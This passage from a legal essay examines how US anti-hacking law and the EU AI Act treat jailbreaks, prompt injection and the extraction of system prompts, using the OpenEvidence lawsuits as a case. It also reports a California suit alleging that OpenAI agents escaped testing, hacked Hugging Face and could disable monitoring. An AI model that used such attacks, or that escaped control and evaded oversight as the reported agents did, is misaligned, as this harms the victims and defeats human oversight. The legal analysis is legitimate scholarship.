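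The broader reading would also be hard to limit. If defacing a sign counts as hacking, so might wearing make-up to avoid recognition by airport cameras, particularly as the Act requires less proof of harm for government computers used in security. The Act also punishes attempts, so Calo and colleagues ask whether the founder would then be attempting to hack every car that passes the sign, including those driven by people.

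### What *Van Buren* changed

The legal question for a jailbreak on the user's own account is whether it "exceeds authorized access". The user is allowed to log in and send messages, but the terms of service forbid what the messages ask for. Until 2021, American appeal courts disagreed about whether such use exceeded authorized access. Siva Kumar and colleagues counted four circuits, covering states such as Massachusetts and Texas, where using permitted access for an improper purpose could break the law. In three others, including those for New York and California, a user could break the law only by getting past a technical barrier.

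The Supreme Court addressed the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to search a police database that he was allowed to use for his job, but not for that purpose. The court ruled that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the Act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. It described access as a gate that is either up or down. It did not decide whether contracts and policies can put part of a computer off limits, or whether only technical barriers can.

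Before the ruling, Siva Kumar and colleagues predicted a narrow reading and worked out what it would mean for eight kinds of attack on machine learning. Seven of the eight were at least possible violations of the access offence under the broad reading, but only two were under the narrow one: tampering with a model as somebody downloads it, and exploiting flaws in the underlying ordinary software. Copying a model by querying it was a possible violation only under the broad reading, which leaves companies that object to distillation relying mostly on their contracts.

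They thought the narrow reading would improve security. Researchers read terms of service and may abandon a test for fear of prosecution, even though the criminals they are trying to stop ignore those terms. A company that can't use its terms to threaten people with the anti-hacking law also has more reason to build technical protection. This is plausible, though some of that protection has since proved hard to build.

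A jailbreak on one's own account is therefore probably not an access offence, as long as the provider hasn't barred the user. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a company broke the law by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. A jailbreaker who loses an account and returns under a new name might be in a similar position. It is also unclear whether a safeguard classifier counts as a gate. It blocks answers by technical means, but it does so based on what a message says rather than a fixed list of who may see what.

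The damage offence is another risk. Siva Kumar and colleagues considered "reprogramming", in which special queries make a model do a task its creator didn't intend, such as making an image classifier count squares. They thought this would violate the damage provision because the queries are commands that impair the system's integrity. That seems doubtful for an ordinary jailbreak, which changes one conversation and leaves the model unchanged for everyone else. It is even more doubtful after *Van Buren*, where the Supreme Court said the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms, such as corrupted files.

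A planted instruction looks more like a break-in than a jailbreak does. The fraudster who hides a paragraph in an email never logs in to the company's systems, but ends up with a price list that was off limits. The closest example in Calo and colleagues' paper is a television advertisement containing a sound that people don't recognise as speech but that makes a woman's voice assistant publish her location to a violent former partner. They saw a good argument that the sound is a "command" sent to a protected computer, and a good reply that it works through voice control, which the assistant's owner left open to anyone in earshot. A company's mailbox is also open to strangers, but the company has not agreed to let them search its files, so the argument for liability is stronger.

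| Act | Access offence | Damage offence |
|---|---|---|
| Using a stolen key | Yes | Doubtful, unless the thief also alters or disables something |
| Altering a road sign | Probably not | Disputed, but probably not |
| Jailbreaking a model on one's own account | Probably not, unless the provider has barred the user | Doubtful |
| Planting an instruction that makes an agent leak files | Arguable | Stronger if the agent also deletes or changes data |

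### Prompt injection in court

The best-known lawsuits over prompt injection use the term in its broad sense, for things a user types. OpenEvidence, which runs a chatbot for doctors, sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical in a Massachusetts federal court in February 2025. In its complaint, OpenEvidence (2025) described prompt injection as malicious inputs disguised as legitimate prompts and accused Pathway of dozens of such attacks to obtain OpenEvidence's system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider gives a model. Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence also accused Pathway of impersonating a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida, to get past a restriction on non-medical users.

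OpenEvidence sued Pathway Medical for theft of trade secrets, violation of the CFAA, circumvention of copyright protection, breach of contract and unfair competition. Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) is the fullest argument that prompting a public chatbot is lawful, but as a party's brief, it leaves out the counterarguments.

Pathway said the whole dispute concerned one 15-minute chat in which its chief medical officer learned nothing secret. American law forbids acquiring, using or disclosing a trade secret by improper means, and Pathway argued that a failed attempt does none of these. As for the CFAA, anyone could use a limited version of the chatbot without logging in, and an appeal court had held in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* that the public parts of a website have no access limits for a visitor to exceed. Pathway added that the Act doesn't cover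 the cost of blocking a competitor's accounts. The officer, a licensed Canadian doctor with no American provider number, had entered an invalid one. Pathway said OpenEvidence's own staff had used invalid numbers to try out Pathway's product.

On copyright, Pathway cited a 2024 report in which the US Copyright Office found that the ban on circumventing copyright protection does not inhibit research that uses adversarial prompts to get around a model's safeguards. That finding complicates Microsoft's claim against Storm-2139, which treats getting past its content filters as circumvention. Microsoft can answer that the group also used stolen keys and special software.

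The law firm Troutman (2025) noted that the case leaves unsettled whether instructions can still be a trade secret if the model reveals them to anyone who asks in the right way. The law protects information only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Training a model not to reveal its instructions is a measure, but one known to fail fairly often. Lying about one's identity could matter more than the wording of the prompts used to extract the instructions, because misrepresentation is an improper means under trade-secret law, while reverse engineering is lawful.

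No court settled this. In August 2025 Doximity, a larger competitor that OpenEvidence had also sued, announced its purchase of Pathway. The same month, OpenEvidence amended its complaint against Pathway, dropping the trade-secret and copyright claims but keeping the one for breach of contract, according to Steptoe, another law firm. OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway suit in October 2025, saying it would pursue the allegations in the Doximity case (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). A third suit, against Veracity Health, ended in a settlement soon afterwards. In October 2026, OpenEvidence and Doximity were reported to have settled as well (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026).

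OpenEvidence's lead lawyer had said that only the technical facts were new and the legal principles were well established, according to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*. The company's decision to drop its trade-secret claim against Pathway suggests it was less confident, at least on those facts. A contract claim is simpler because it doesn't require proof of a secret or a break-in. But the company has to show that the user agreed to its terms, and Pathway argued that people who used the site without registering never had.

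### What providers owe under the EU's AI Act

The CFAA puts no pressure on providers because it creates no liability for designing a vulnerable product. The EU's AI Act does put pressure on them, partly through its definitions of "intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Such misuse can result from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of its intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Jailbreaks have circulated since the first popular chatbots, so a provider could hardly call one unforeseeable. A customer can also take on the provider's duties by changing a system's purpose to a high-risk one. For example, the expense company would count as the provider of a high-risk system if it began using its assistant to decide whom to dismiss.

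Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The article lists poisoned training data and adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. A supplier who hides an instruction in an invoice is clearly a third party. The wording fits an employee who jailbreaks the assistant less well, because the employee is an authorised user, but the duty to assess foreseeable misuse still covers that case. An assistant that approves everything because of a bad score would fall under the accuracy and robustness requirements.

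The high-risk category covers uses such as sorting job applications and judging creditworthiness, so an assistant that only checks receipts probably falls outside it. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

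Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, whatever their customers use the models for. Since 2 August 2025, these developers have had to test their models with adversarial methods, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from attack. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. For now, the law requires more of a company that trains a leading model than of one that sells a CV screener built on it.

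### Whether being easy to trick is bad security

American law has no equivalent of Article 15, but Calo and colleagues thought existing law could serve some of the same purposes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, already pursues companies with poor security for "unfair or deceptive" practices. If a company must take reasonable steps to stop thieves from breaking into its systems and stealing customer records, it would be odd to require no steps to stop them from tricking its model into revealing the same records.

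Calo and colleagues saw that this was in tension with their warning against treating tricking as hacking. They answered that the FTC could create a separate category for products that are too easy to fool, without making criminals of the people who fool them. The two rules have different purposes, so a broad duty for companies is consistent with a narrow definition of criminal hacking.

A more serious problem is what the duty would require. No provider can make a model impossible to trick, and Calo and colleagues left open what "too easy" would mean. Negligence law has an old way of handling this, which some American courts put as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is careless if its cost B is less than the probability P of the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the size of the loss L:

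B < P × L

Suppose the expense company ran its assistant for a client and paid claims with the client's money. Checking payments every day instead of every Friday would cut the largest possible loss from €105,000 to €15,000. If a loss that large has a 5% chance of happening in a year, daily checks save the client 0.05 × €90,000, or €4,500 a year on average. A company that could make the checks for €2,000 would look careless if it skipped them.

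Nobody knows the true probability of a new kind of attack, so the formula is more a way of arguing than a calculation. It is still useful for focusing the argument on existing precautions. A court could reasonably fault a provider for omitting defences that several competitors already use, or for giving an agent permissions it didn't need. But if it faulted a provider merely because a skilled team broke its model after a week, almost every provider would be negligent.

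### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A person who did that would clearly have committed the access offence. But the CFAA punishes intentional acts, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have ordered or wanted the attack. Companies are normally liable for what their employees do at work, but that rule doesn't directly cover models, because they aren't employees.

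California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over decisions that people made. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance. It accuses OpenAI of removing safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, testing them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and missing signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and argues that talk of rogue AI obscures this.

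The suit also alleges deception. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. He also said OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

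It is a weak defence to say that other laboratories have the same problem, and it may even help the state, because a danger that every laboratory knows about is easier to foresee. The nuisance claim is more open to challenge, because a public nuisance has to interfere with rights shared by a community or a considerable number of people. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets and had not affected its other customer-facing models or data. The state will presumably have to persuade the court that the continuing risk to the public matters more than the damage done in July. It cites OpenAI's report in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

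The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, though courts can count violations in other ways. Two other demands could hurt the company more. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it wants a judge to order changes to how the company tests its models.

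If the state wins, a developer would be held responsible for an agent's attack because of how the developer built and supervised the tests, and no court would have to decide what the agent intended. This reasoning would be harder to apply to a small company that rents an agent and can't see how the developer trained it. European law has a similar gap. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, and it is unclear which rule covers a test that accidentally escapes into the real world.

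### Protection for people who test systems

Anyone who tests an AI system without its owner's permission takes a legal risk, since the CFAA has no exception for research. Calo and colleagues recommended adding one, arguing that the public relies on outsiders to check AI systems for safety, bias and threats to privacy. Companies have a motive to suppress embarrassing findings, and the threat of a lawsuit can stop even a researcher who would win in court but can't afford the legal fees.

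The main objection is that attackers would claim the exception too. In the chat logs that Cisco Talos studied, many people told a model they were doing authorised tests, and some may have been telling the truth. Even an honest tester can do damage, for example by reading real customers' messages while proving that a planted email works. Companies also say, with some reason, that bug bounties already give researchers permission, but a bounty covers only what the company includes, and several leading developers exclude jailbreaks.

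An exception for security testers can depend on their conduct as well as their stated motives. It could require them to use their own accounts where possible, take no more data than they need to prove the flaw, and report it promptly. A thief who copied 54 databases would not qualify, whatever he said about his intentions.

American researchers already have some protection from court rulings and federal policy. *Van Buren* makes it much harder to treat a breach of terms as hacking. Siva Kumar and colleagues also cite *Sandvig v. Barr*, a 2020 ruling that academics who planned to break consumer websites' terms for their research would not be committing a crime under the CFAA. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't bind private companies or state prosecutors, and a later administration can withdraw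 it. It also may not cover testing a chatbot for bias, which isn't a security flaw in the usual sense.

Copyright law has exceptions for encryption research and some security testing. In 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against a new exception for research on generative AI, partly because it thought much of that research didn't involve circumvention. That opinion is useful to researchers, but it isn't a firm exemption. None of these protections stops a provider from closing a tester's account or suing for breach of contract, and a tester who has clicked "I agree" has a weaker defense than Pathway did.
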